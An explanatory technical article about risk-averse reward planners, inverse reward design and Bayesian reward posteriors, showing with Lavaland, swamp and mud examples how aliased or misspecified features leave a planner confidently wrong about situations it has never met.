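# Undetected novelty: when a risk-averse planner is confident about a situation it has never met

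## What is a risk-averse reward planner, and what switches its caution on?

A risk-averse reward planner is a program that chooses actions while it is still uncertain what its designer wants. It keeps a range of candidate reward functions, each with a probability, and marks down any plan whose value differs a lot between candidates. Researchers in reinforcement learning and robotics developed such planners to guard against rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind but may fail in situations she never considered.

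The usual setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. It has states (such as the cells of a map), actions, probabilities of reaching each state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A trajectory, written $\xi$, is the series of states a plan passes through. An ordinary planner looks for the trajectory with the highest total reward.

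Reward functions seldom take the raw state as input. A feature map, written $\phi$, first turns the state into a list of numbers. Engineers build some feature maps by hand and train others from data. In the simplest case the reward is then a weighted sum,

$$r(s; w) = w \cdot \phi(s), \qquad r(\xi; w) = w \cdot \phi(\xi),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features of all the states along the trajectory. On a map with dirt, grass, lava and a target, $\phi(s)$ can consist of four indicators: a 1 for the terrain in that cell and a 0 for each of the others. Then $\phi(\xi)$ counts the steps on each terrain, and $w$ lists what a step on each is worth.

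The planner needs a value for $w$, but the evidence rarely determines it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), studied a machine that infers a reward function by watching an expert. In their opening example, a problem with four states, the expert's behaviour is consistent with a large reward at any one of three of them. They therefore replaced the single best guess with a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that function were the true one.

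A planner usually works with samples $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from the posterior and scores a state under each one. The reward spread is the standard deviation of those scores. For a linear reward, it equals $\sqrt{\phi(s)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(s)}$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights.

### A written reward as evidence

Besides watching an expert, a planner can learn about the intended reward from the reward function that the designer wrote down, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). An ordinary planner takes this proxy reward as the definition of the task. Inverse reward design treats it as evidence about the reward the designer intended, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. The central assumption is that a designer tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, by her true standard, in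 the training environment, which implies nothing about how the proxy performs elsewhere.

Write $\tilde w$ for the proxy weights, $w^*$ for the true ones and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of a robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The observation model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right),$$

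so a proxy is likely to the extent that the behaviour it produces in training scores well under the true weights. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at her job. At $\beta = 0$ the proxy carries no information, and as $\beta$ grows the model approaches a designer who always picks the best proxy available. Turning this round with Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

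The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. It prevents the inference from favouring a $w$ just because that $w$ puts a high value on all behaviour. Computing the sum exactly takes a lot of computation, because each proxy requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it first by using a finite sample of proxies, and alternatively by pretending that the robot had watched about $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$ and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

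Suppose the feature map has an entry for lava but the training map contains no lava. Every trajectory on that map then has a lava count of zero, so the lava entry is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in the feature counts behind every term of $\tilde Z(w)$. Because the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero, the evidence is equally probable whether that weight is −100 or +100. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. The proxy does narrow down the grass weight, because changing that weight changes which training routes are good.

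The designer may well have entered a reward for lava, or left it at zero. A literal planner would act on that number, but under inverse reward design the number has no influence, because any other would have produced the same behaviour in training.

### Why the average reward is not enough

A planner with a reward posterior could maximise expected reward. For a linear reward, though, $\mathbb{E}[w \cdot \phi(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot \phi(\xi)$, so the posterior affects the plan only through its mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved more generally that the policy that minimises expected loss over a distribution of reward functions is the optimal policy for the average reward function. They welcomed the result because it turns a hard minimisation into an ordinary planning problem. But it is a problem for a designer worried about lava, because the planner makes the same plan whether the lava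 weight is known to be −1 or might be −12 or +9, with a mean of −1.

Two rules bring the spread back in. The worst-case rule, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, scores each trajectory by its lowest value under any sample:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \min_i \; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

The other rule subtracts a penalty from the mean, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the caution:

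$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \Big[\, \operatorname{mean}_i\big(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)\big) - \lambda\, \operatorname{std}_i\big(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)\big) \Big].$$

*GEM* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, applies the same expression to value estimates from an ensemble of separately trained models, and it measures uncertainty by how much the models disagree.

A made-up example shows the difference. In all three posterior samples, reaching the target has a reward of 10 and each step on dirt has a reward of −1, but the lava weights are −12, 0 and +9. A shortcut to the target crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses eight cells of dirt.

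| Route | Value under the three samples | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 1 × std |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut over lava | −5, 7, 16 | 6 | −5 | −2.6 |
| Detour on dirt | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averaging planner drives over the lava, while both cautious planners go around it. The planner with the penalty rule goes around for any $\lambda$ above about 0.47; below that, the shortcut's higher mean outweighs the penalty for disagreement.

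Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly this experiment on a small grid. Their planner starts with the reward of every tile except one, whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It then observes a single demonstration, consistent with both cutting through the unknown tile and avoiding it. When it plans on the posterior mean, it values the route through the tile at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it cuts through. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the value of the route through the tile drops to 2.7 and the planner goes round. The penalty is proportional to the multiplier $\lambda$, so a multiplier of 1 would have left that route at about 5.35, still slightly ahead. The planner takes the detour only if the multiplier times the standard deviation exceeds the uncertain route's apparent advantage.

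The two rules are closely related. Earlier work on reward models for language models, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), had tried the mean, the worst case and the mean minus a multiple of the variance as separate recipes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula, $-\tau \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\tau}]$. This is the value of a response when an adversary may shift probability toward low rewards but incurs a penalty, set by $\tau$, for departing from the posterior. The value approaches the mean as $\tau$ becomes very large and the worst case as $\tau$ approaches zero. If the posterior is Gaussian, the value is exactly the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) offers another compromise, with a single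 parameter that moves the objective from average performance to performance under the worst part of the reward distribution.

### Worst compared with what?

The worst-case rule has a complication that expected reward does not. Suppose the third sample in the table put every route 20 points lower, so that the shortcut is worth −4 and the detour −18. Under that sample the shortcut is still better by 14, and no comparison between routes has changed. Yet the worst case of the detour is now −18, against −5 for the shortcut, and the cautious planner drives into the lava. (The penalty rule, with $\lambda = 1$, makes the same switch.)

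Evidence about behaviour cannot rule out such shifts, because behaviour reveals only how trajectories compare with one another. An engineer can also introduce them without noticing, by choosing a different zero point for her features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore took each sample's rewards and subtracted the value that the same sample gives to a shared baseline. With the starting state as baseline, the robot tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree about everything else. With the average feature counts from training as baseline, it falls back on its training behaviour. They also tried comparing each trajectory with all the alternatives available under the same sample. The training baseline worked best in their preliminary runs, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. For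 example, standing still is a sensible default for a robot on a lawn but a poor one for a car on a motorway.

The same runs showed a larger benefit from taking the minimum separately at each time step, $\sum_t \min_i w_i \cdot \phi(s_t)$, instead of once for the whole trajectory. This is more conservative because a different sample can supply the worst case at each step. Their explanation is that a planner has only finitely many samples. With a separate minimum at each step, one sample can have a bad weight for lava and another a bad weight for something else, whereas with one minimum for the whole trajectory, a single sample must have bad weights for every kind of terrain.

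### Lava with a feature of its own

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world with the four terrains of the earlier example. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They tested several versions, including one with a terrain classifier that has no class for lava and one with two sensors whose readings stop agreeing at test time. In the simplest version, the feature map contains a lava indicator, which is always zero in training.

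A planner that optimised the proxy reward as written went straight across the lava when that was the shorter way to the target. The planner with inverse reward design and the worst-case rule went round, although nobody had told it that lava was bad. On a lava cell the indicator is 1, so the cell's reward is the lava weight, which the training evidence did not constrain. Some samples make that weight very negative. The worst-case rule takes the minimum over samples, so the cell gets a very low reward and the planner chooses a longer route over dirt.

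The planner also had no reason to think lava was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would have made the same detour around a pot of gold. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) observed this drawback in a similar grid world. While the posterior was still wide, his cautious planners kept to very safe routes that earned much less reward, and under the more cautious settings they stayed close to the start. He calls the problem "blindness to success". Of the settings he compared, a mild variance penalty gave the best balance between reward and certainty.

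A robotics experiment resembles the lava case. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) had a person steer a simulated ground vehicle through a mud-free part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt, then sent the vehicle to places where mud lay in the way. A standard learner left mud's weight at its starting value of zero, which made mud preferable to grass. Mud made up 17% of its path in one test and 90% in another. The Bayesian version with a uniform prior avoided mud completely in both tests, though its path in the first grew from 267 to 436 units. In a third test, it reduced the share of mud only from 31% to 21%.

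The posterior mean of mud's weight kept the robot out of the mud, and the method's special rule for uncertain terrain never applied. That rule gives a terrain the lowest available weight once the uncertainty about its weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold. Ellis and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.99, and the uncertainty for mud was 0.981. The robot therefore used the posterior mean, −0.687, which was low partly because the permitted values ran from −2 to 1. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have applied, and the robot would have treated grass as severely as mud.

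### What the caution depends on

Lava in the test maps and mud in the village are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different source than the training data. More of the familiar dirt would be in-distribution. The planning rules use the values $w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$ and how far apart they lie, so none of them measures this difference. If the samples agree about a trajectory, its worst case equals its mean and its standard deviation is zero, so both risk-averse rules give it the same value as the averaging planner. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't change this, because it multiplies a standard deviation of zero.

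Hahami and colleagues note that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the posterior behind it, and a posterior can be narrow without good reason. Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL, an earlier and faster method for approximating the reward posterior, on a grid of nine states. In five of them, AVRIL gave a standard deviation below 0.2, while a careful calculation gave between 40 and 64. A cautious planner relying on AVRIL's estimates would have had almost no reason for caution in those five states.

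The planner detected the novelty in Lavaland and in the village because someone had already given it a place in the feature map. Liampas also did this in a further experiment that introduced new features in stages. Each feature had a slot from the start, which stayed at zero until the feature was introduced. Ellis and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their method, which needs a feature indicator for any terrain whose weight is unknown. The planner detours around the lava only if the unfamiliar thing changes $\phi$ in a direction that the training evidence did not constrain, so that the samples give it different rewards and the reward spread rises.

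## When does a new situation leave the caution switched off?

The planner stays confident about a new situation if that situation has exactly the same features as a familiar one, or if its features are new but training has already determined their value. In both cases the posterior samples agree about the reward, so the risk-averse rules, which respond only to disagreement, do not make the planner cautious.

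### Two situations with the same features

Aliasing means that two situations of different value receive the same features. The argument that caution cannot help here has three premises:

1. The planner's uncertainty is a distribution over the weights $w$ and nothing else.
2. A state $s$ affects the reward only through its features $\phi(s)$.
3. The new state has the same features as a familiar one: $\phi(s_{\text{new}}) = \phi(s_{\text{fam}})$.

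It follows that $w_i \cdot \phi(s_{\text{new}}) = w_i \cdot \phi(s_{\text{fam}})$ for every sample $w_i$. The samples therefore disagree about the new state exactly as much as they do about the familiar one. Both states have the same list of scores, and so the same mean, standard deviation and worst case. No value of $\lambda$ separates them, and neither does any other rule that uses only these scores.

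The argument also holds when the reward is nonlinear. If a neural network $f_w$ computes the reward from the features, $f_w(\phi(s))$ is still the same for both states. More evidence about dirt doesn't help, because it narrows the posterior's spread for dirt and therefore also for any lava that has dirt's features. A thoroughly trained planner is therefore less cautious about that lava than a barely trained one. An engineer can avoid this result only by changing one of the argument's premises, for example by adding a detector that works on the raw state.

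*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car represents a real street the same way whether or not an ambulance is there, so it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the simulator cannot fix this. The paper calls a simulator state a blind spot if the action learned there is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it.

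Under this definition, one report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but even many reports of acceptable actions do not rule out a blind spot. If one in a thousand of the real streets that map to a simulator state contains an ambulance, checking 100 of those streets at random will turn up no ambulance about 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long dealt with another version of the problem, in which both situations occur during training. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) defines perceptual aliasing as the case in which an agent cannot always choose the right action from what it perceives. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of an agent locked in a dark room that contains either a treasure, worth +1 at every step, or a tiger. Both rooms look dark, so the agent has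 the same internal state in each. A value calculation based on that state gives $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$, half the value of the treasure room, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards.

That estimate is a compromise between two kinds of experience, and the conflict between them is a warning of aliasing. Some older algorithms look for this conflict in the signs of the learning updates, which are positive when an outcome was better than expected and negative when it was worse. A planner trained only on dirt has no such conflict in its data. It gives lava the same estimate as dirt, and it would get no evidence against that estimate until it drove onto the lava.

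Exact matches may be rare in practice. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent does register, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If so, the third premise holds only approximately, and whether the caution stays off depends on how the planner responds to a difference in the features.

### New features, settled value

The spread of a linear reward, $\sqrt{\phi(s)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(s)}$, can be low even for a feature vector that never occurred in training. The vector only has to point in a direction where the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ is small.

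Which directions those are is easiest to see when the evidence consists of $m$ states with noisy measurements of their rewards. With a simple Gaussian prior, $\Sigma$ is then proportional to the inverse of

$$\Lambda = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi(s_j)\,\phi(s_j)^\top + \kappa I,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the prior and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each training state increases $\Lambda$ along its own feature vector and so reduces the uncertainty in that direction. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the corresponding rule for planning from recorded data: estimate a value that is linear in the features, then subtract a penalty based on $\Lambda$. But $\Lambda$ is a sum, so it doesn't preserve which individual states went into it. A new state gets a low spread if it combines directions that training has pinned down, even if nothing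 in training had that combination.

Suppose dirt has the features (1, 0) and grass (0, 1), and training has established that dirt is worth −1 and grass −3. The robot comes to a swamp, which its feature map encodes as half dirt and half grass, (½, ½). Every plausible reward function gives the swamp about −2. If the weights for dirt and grass each have an independent standard deviation of 0.1, the spread for the swamp is $\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.0025} \approx 0.07$, so the planner is more confident about the swamp than about dirt or grass. The calculation would be the same if the swamp were deep enough to submerge the robot, because the features don't include depth.

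Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, described a system that translates questions into formal expressions. It answers only if all the models that fit its training data give the same answer, and otherwise returns "don't know". They assumed noiseless training data and proved that the linear models fitting it perfectly all give the same answer for an input exactly when that input is a weighted sum of training inputs, where weights may be negative. For example, the system can interpret "area of Ohio" even if the phrase wasn't in its training data, because it equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa".

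In this case the confidence was justified. On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every answer the system gave was correct, and it recovered 59% of the full expressions. Low spread on new combinations is often successful generalisation, and a planner without it would have to learn every situation separately. But Khani and colleagues can guarantee correct answers only if the true mapping is one of the models under consideration. That condition suits GeoQuery, where "Ohio" contributes the same thing to a question about area as to one about cities, but not a swamp, whose value isn't the average of the values of dirt and grass.

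A similar calculation can go badly wrong in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, the planner would probably have no reward function close to the true one. In their maps the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. If these are pure colours, yellow is (1, 1, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and red is (1, 0, 0), so red is yellow minus green. In one set of experiments their proxy reward was +1 for the target and −0.2 for grass. A planner that is certain of those two values is also certain that lava is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is more than the target. If it were also certain of the value of a brown with a little blue in it, it would be confident about the value of every colour.

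The same formula appears in the reward models that developers use to train language models. These models score an answer from its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for measuring uncertainty in such models, including one that computes the spread as $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the embedding. The training data are pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, so $H$ accumulates the differences between the two embeddings in each pair. An answer can therefore have a high spread even if its properties are common in the training data. If both answers in every pair had some property to the same degree, the data provide no evidence about how that property should affect the score.

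*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a formula for the quantity that matters during training, the margin by which an answer's score exceeds the average of its group. For a linear reward, the spread of this margin depends only on the difference between the answer's features and the average features. An answer with exactly the average features has zero margin and zero spread, however strange its text is. Reward spread measures how little evidence there is about value in some direction of feature space, which often goes along with novelty but isn't the same thing.

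### A route over lava

On a small map, reaching the target has a value of 20, each cell of dirt has a value of −1, and each cell of lava has a true value of −50. The short route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, so it is worth 20 − 4 − 100 = −84. The detour crosses ten cells of dirt, so it is worth 20 − 10 = 10. Training has settled the values of dirt and the target, but the posterior for lava's weight has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 20. Lava therefore has the same expected value as dirt, and only the spread of the posterior can make the planner avoid it.

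If lava has its own feature, the short route has a mean of 20 − 4 − 2 = 14 and a standard deviation of 2 × 20 = 40. Under the penalty rule it scores $14 - 40\lambda$, compared with 10 for the detour, so the planner takes the detour for any $\lambda$ above 0.1.

If the feature map maps lava to dirt, the short route appears to be six cells of dirt. It scores 14 for every $\lambda$, so the planner drives over the lava and ends up with −84. It would take the same route if lava were −5,000 a cell instead of −50, because the calculation doesn't include how dangerous the lava is.

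Between these two extremes, the lava may leave a trace. Suppose a lava cell registers as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of lava and $1 - \varepsilon$ of dirt. The mean is still 14, but the spread is now $40\varepsilon$, so the planner takes the detour only if $40\varepsilon\lambda > 4$, or

$$\varepsilon > \frac{2}{20\lambda}.$$

The short route's apparent advantage is 2 per lava cell, and the standard deviation of lava's weight is 20, so at $\lambda = 1$ the trace has to exceed 0.1.

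| Trace of lava ($\varepsilon$) | Spread of the short route | Planner goes round if $\lambda$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | no value is enough |

More risk aversion therefore helps when there is a faint trace, but not when there is no trace at all. The worst-case rule has the same limitation. If the worst posterior sample for lava lies $k$ standard deviations below the mean, this rule gives the short route the same score as a penalty with $\lambda = k$. Drawing more samples tends to increase $k$, but that makes no difference when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

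Strong risk aversion also has a drawback, because no real posterior is perfectly certain about dirt. Suppose the standard deviation of dirt's weight is 0.2, and the engineer sets $\lambda$ to 10 to catch faint traces. The detour's ten cells now have a combined standard deviation of 2, so the detour scores 10 − 20 = −10. Staying put scores 0, so a robot that could see the lava clearly would not set out. If the lava looks like dirt, though, the short route has only six apparent dirt cells and scores 14 − 12 = 2, so the planner prefers driving over the lava to standing still. The higher $\lambda$ has widened the short route's lead over the detour from 4 to 12, because the longer safe route contains more of the ordinary uncertainty that the planner can measure.

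In his grid world, Liampas found that when the agent was very uncertain about the reward function, the variance under the risk-averse planner was almost half that under the ordinary one. He took this as a sign that the method offers safety in unknown environments. But that variance comes from the agent's own posterior, so it reflects only dangers that the features register. In the lava example with settled dirt, the route over the unregistered lava has zero variance, so it would count as perfectly safe by this measure.

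### Low spread and a wrong reward

Undetected novelty becomes a failure when the planner assigns the wrong reward and the reward spread is too low for the penalty to change the plan. The threshold for the spread depends on the alternatives. In the example, the spread was too low whenever $\lambda$ times the spread was less than the short route's apparent advantage of 4.

The number of standard deviations between the estimate and the truth shows how badly miscalibrated the planner is. The short route's true value is 98 below the estimate of 14. That gap is about 2.5 standard deviations with the lava fully visible, which is unlucky but within what the posterior allowed for, and 49 standard deviations with a trace of 0.05.

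*RewardUQ* draws a similar distinction for language models. Each method gives every answer a score with an interval around it, and the comparison of two answers counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. A confident comparison that ranks the wrong answer higher is "confident false", and the benchmark's ranking score penalises it. Across base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, increasing the size brought diminishing gains on this score. *RewardUQ* attributes this to larger models' greater overconfidence, so a bigger reward model may not be much protection. A planner can also make confident errors about something familiar, for example if it learned the wrong value for dirt from mislabelled data.

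Three borderline cases test the definition.

**Harmless aliasing.** A robot trained on brown dirt comes to red dirt, and its features are the same for both. The feature map has discarded a difference that doesn't matter, as it should. The spread is low, but this does no harm because the reward of −1 is correct.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an exact condition for when lost differences are harmless. Their learner receives $A\phi(s)$ instead of $\phi(s)$, where $A$ is a matrix that may drop or merge features. The lost differences are the vectors $v$ with $Av = 0$, which together make up the kernel of $A$. With the true weights $w^*$ scaled to length 1, they define the teaching risk as

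$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\; \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, the differences the learner can't see don't affect the true reward. If $\rho$ is positive, two plans that look the same to the learner can differ in true value by up to $\rho$ times the distance between their feature counts.

In their example, five cells lie in a row, with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy walks right and then alternates between the last two cells. The mirror-image policy does the same on the left and collects negative rewards, but the two policies are equally good under every reward function the learner can represent. The middle cell has a reward of zero, so the learner's one feature carries no information about value, and $\rho$ reaches its maximum of 1.

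The robot that reads lava as dirt cannot see the difference when a lava cell replaces a dirt cell. The true weights for dirt, lava and target are −1, −50 and 20, which give a teaching risk of about 0.64. Multiplying this by the length of the weight vector (53.9) and by the distance between the real and apparent feature counts of the short route (2.83) gives 98, the gap between the route's apparent value of 14 and its true value of −84. If lava were worth the same as dirt, the teaching risk would be zero. The robot can't calculate the teaching risk because it doesn't have the true weights, and it can't distinguish red dirt from lava using its own numbers.

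**A good thing that looks ordinary.** Suppose the two lava cells are instead pots of gold worth 50 each, again with the features of dirt. The spread is low and the reward is wrong, so both conditions hold. The planner takes the short route because it looks slightly better than the detour, and collects 20 − 4 + 100 = 116. If it had noticed the novelty, with the same wide posterior as for the lava, it would have taken the detour and earned only 10. It still makes sense to call this a failure of detection, because the planner got the gold by luck and would have driven over lava for the same reason. Such errors are dangerous only when the planner overestimates the new thing.

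**The planner accepts a visible danger.** With the lava fully visible and $\lambda = 0.05$, the short route scores 14 − 2 = 12, so the planner crosses and the result is the same −84. Here the spread was high, but the designer had asked for very little caution, which she can fix by raising $\lambda$. The village robot's uncertainty about mud was also high, and a slightly lower threshold would have triggered its special rule. Neither case is undetected novelty, though someone who saw only the robot in the lava couldn't tell the difference.

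Under the same two conditions, the mathematical guarantees for pessimistic planning don't apply. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a planner that learns from a fixed set of records and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Such planners can fail because a plan that the records cover poorly may look good by chance. Jin and colleagues proved that pessimism removes this source of failure if, with high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimates. On a lava cell that looks like dirt, the error is 49 and the penalty is zero, so this planner doesn't meet that condition. Their result for linear models also assumes that the reward is a linear function of the features, which rules out harmful aliasing because one feature vector cannot have a reward of both −1 and −50.

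### Where the difference gets lost

Information about the world passes through an observation, then a feature map, then a reward function before it reaches the planner's estimate. The difference between lava and dirt can be lost at any of these three stages, and what an engineer can do about it depends on the stage.

The difference between a new situation and a familiar one can be lost at the observation, when the sensors give the same readings for both. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light and registers shape but not colour, while a camera registers colour but not three-dimensional shape. If cooled lava is as flat as a dirt track, a robot that has only lidar gets the same input from both. No later processing of that input can tell them apart, however large the network or carefully computed the posterior. The robot needs another sensor, or a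 memory of earlier readings that happened to differ.

The feature map can give a new situation the same features as a familiar one, even when the sensor readings differ. A terrain classifier with classes only for dirt, grass and target has to give lava one of those three labels, even if the camera image is bright red. A trained network can also map unfamiliar inputs to the same internal representation as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* that a Bayesian linear model on top of features from a conventionally trained network was often nearly as certain where it had little data as where it had plenty. In all these cases the raw input still contains the difference, so a detector that bypasses the feature map could in principle pick it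 up.

At the link from features to value, the planner detects the difference but assigns it the wrong value, so a better camera would not help. The swamp had its own features, (½, ½), and red was a different colour from yellow and green. The planner registered both correctly, but it was confident about their value because it assumed that value is a weighted sum of the features. This is a form of misspecification, in which the true reward function is not among those the planner can represent. A better camera would also not help when a feature keeps its reading but its relation to value changes, as when a sensor that tracked the target on every training map responds to something else on a new one.

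An engineer with recordings of both lava and dirt could find the stage where the difference between them is lost by comparing the sensor readings, then the features, then the rewards, but she has only the recordings of dirt until the robot first encounters lava.

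## What happens when the designer's features have no place for the new thing?

If the designer's features have no place for the new thing, the planner describes it with the old features and values it accordingly. How cautious the planner remains depends on how the designer built those features. With a long list of raw sensor readings, it may still detect that lava is unusual, but with a fixed set of categories, it assigns lava to whichever one fits best.

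### Lava without an indicator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a lava indicator gives the robot an unrealistic advantage, because a designer wouldn't build an indicator for terrain she hadn't thought of. They therefore made a harder version of Lavaland in which the robot receives 50 numbers for each cell instead of the terrain type. The numbers are drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. Lava has its own distribution and, as before, appears only in the test maps.

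The designer wants the target to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgets that lava might exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of turning these values into a proxy reward. In the raw-observation version, she collects 1,000 examples of the known terrains and fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers. In the classifier version, she builds a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns each label its reward.

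With raw observations, the results were about as good as in the simple version with a lava indicator. The planner with inverse reward design avoided lava even though it had no feature for lava and the designer had never penalised it. With the classifier, every method did worse, including the literal planner and both ways of approximating the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the failure rates only in a bar chart without printed values. Its scale is marked up to 0.8 for these harder versions and 0.4 for the simple ones.

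The number of readings helps to explain the success with raw observations. The average readings for dirt, grass and target are three points in a 50-dimensional space, so they span at most three dimensions. If lava's average lies in a random direction, only about 3/50 of its squared length, or 6%, falls within those three dimensions. The other 94% lies in directions where training constrains the reward only weakly, through the scatter of individual readings around their averages. Reward functions that differ only in those directions lead to nearly the same behaviour on the training map, so they all remain in the posterior, including some that give lava a very low reward. The planner therefore avoids the lava under the worst-case rule.

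This is evidence that caution can work without a dedicated feature when conditions are favourable. The 50 numbers are artificial and were constructed so that lava differs from the other terrains. A real camera also produces many numbers, but a dangerous surface may not differ from a safe one in directions that training left undetermined.

### Two reasons why the classifier did worse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the poor results with the classifier differently for the literal planner and for the cautious one.

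Misclassification harms the literal planner because the classifier has to give each lava cell one of three labels, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them "target". Suppose a map has five lava cells and each has an independent one in ten chance of being labeled "target". Then the chance of at least one false target is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. If the classifier picks among the three labels at random, the chance is about 87%. A false target is worse than a lava cell that merely looks harmless, because the planner goes out of its way to reach it. Lava labeled "dirt" is also dangerous, since the proxy ranks dirt above grass and the planner therefore favors crossing such a cell over crossing grass.

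The cautious planner has a harder inference problem with a classifier than with a raw-observation proxy. As far as the description of the experiment shows, its posterior covers linear rewards on the 50 raw readings in both versions. The designer's reward in the raw-observation version is a weighted sum of those readings, so the inference can start from an exact match. With a classifier, the designer's reward drops from 0.1 to −0.2 where the label changes from dirt to grass, which no weighted sum of the readings can do. The planner must then find a linear reward that leads to roughly the same behaviour and work out how far that reward could vary without changing the behaviour. With a limited number of posterior samples, it can fail at this and have no sample in which lava is bad.

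Undetected novelty comes from misclassification, not from the harder inference problem. In the harder inference problem, the difference between lava and dirt is still in the planner's input, so better sampling could restore the planner's caution. Once the classifier has removed that difference, no amount of computation can recover it. If the posterior did stay on the raw readings, the experiment never tested a cautious planner that receives only the labels. The literal planner did receive only labels, but it was not cautious to begin with.

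### A posterior over categories

The result of that missing test can be worked out in advance. Suppose the planner's only features are the classifier's probabilities for the known classes, $p_c(s)$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The planner has a posterior over one weight $w_c$ per class. The spread for any cell then satisfies

$$\operatorname{std}\Big(\sum_c p_c(s)\, w_c\Big) \;\le\; \sum_c p_c(s)\, \operatorname{std}(w_c) \;\le\; \max_c\, \operatorname{std}(w_c).$$

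So the planner can never be more uncertain about a new thing than about the most uncertain known class. If the standard deviations for target, dirt and grass are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the standard deviation for lava is at most 0.2, and the same limit applies to a cliff or a swimming pool. Similarly, under the worst-case rule, no cell can score below the lowest weight that any sample gives to any known class. These limits also apply to a classifier that outputs a single label, since it gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0.

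An uncertain classifier doesn't help much either. If it gives lava probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for target, dirt and grass, lava's expected reward under the designer's numbers is 0.4 + 0.03 − 0.06 = 0.37, which is higher than the value of dirt. The nearly even split might have served as a warning, but the planner only uses the probabilities to compute an average.

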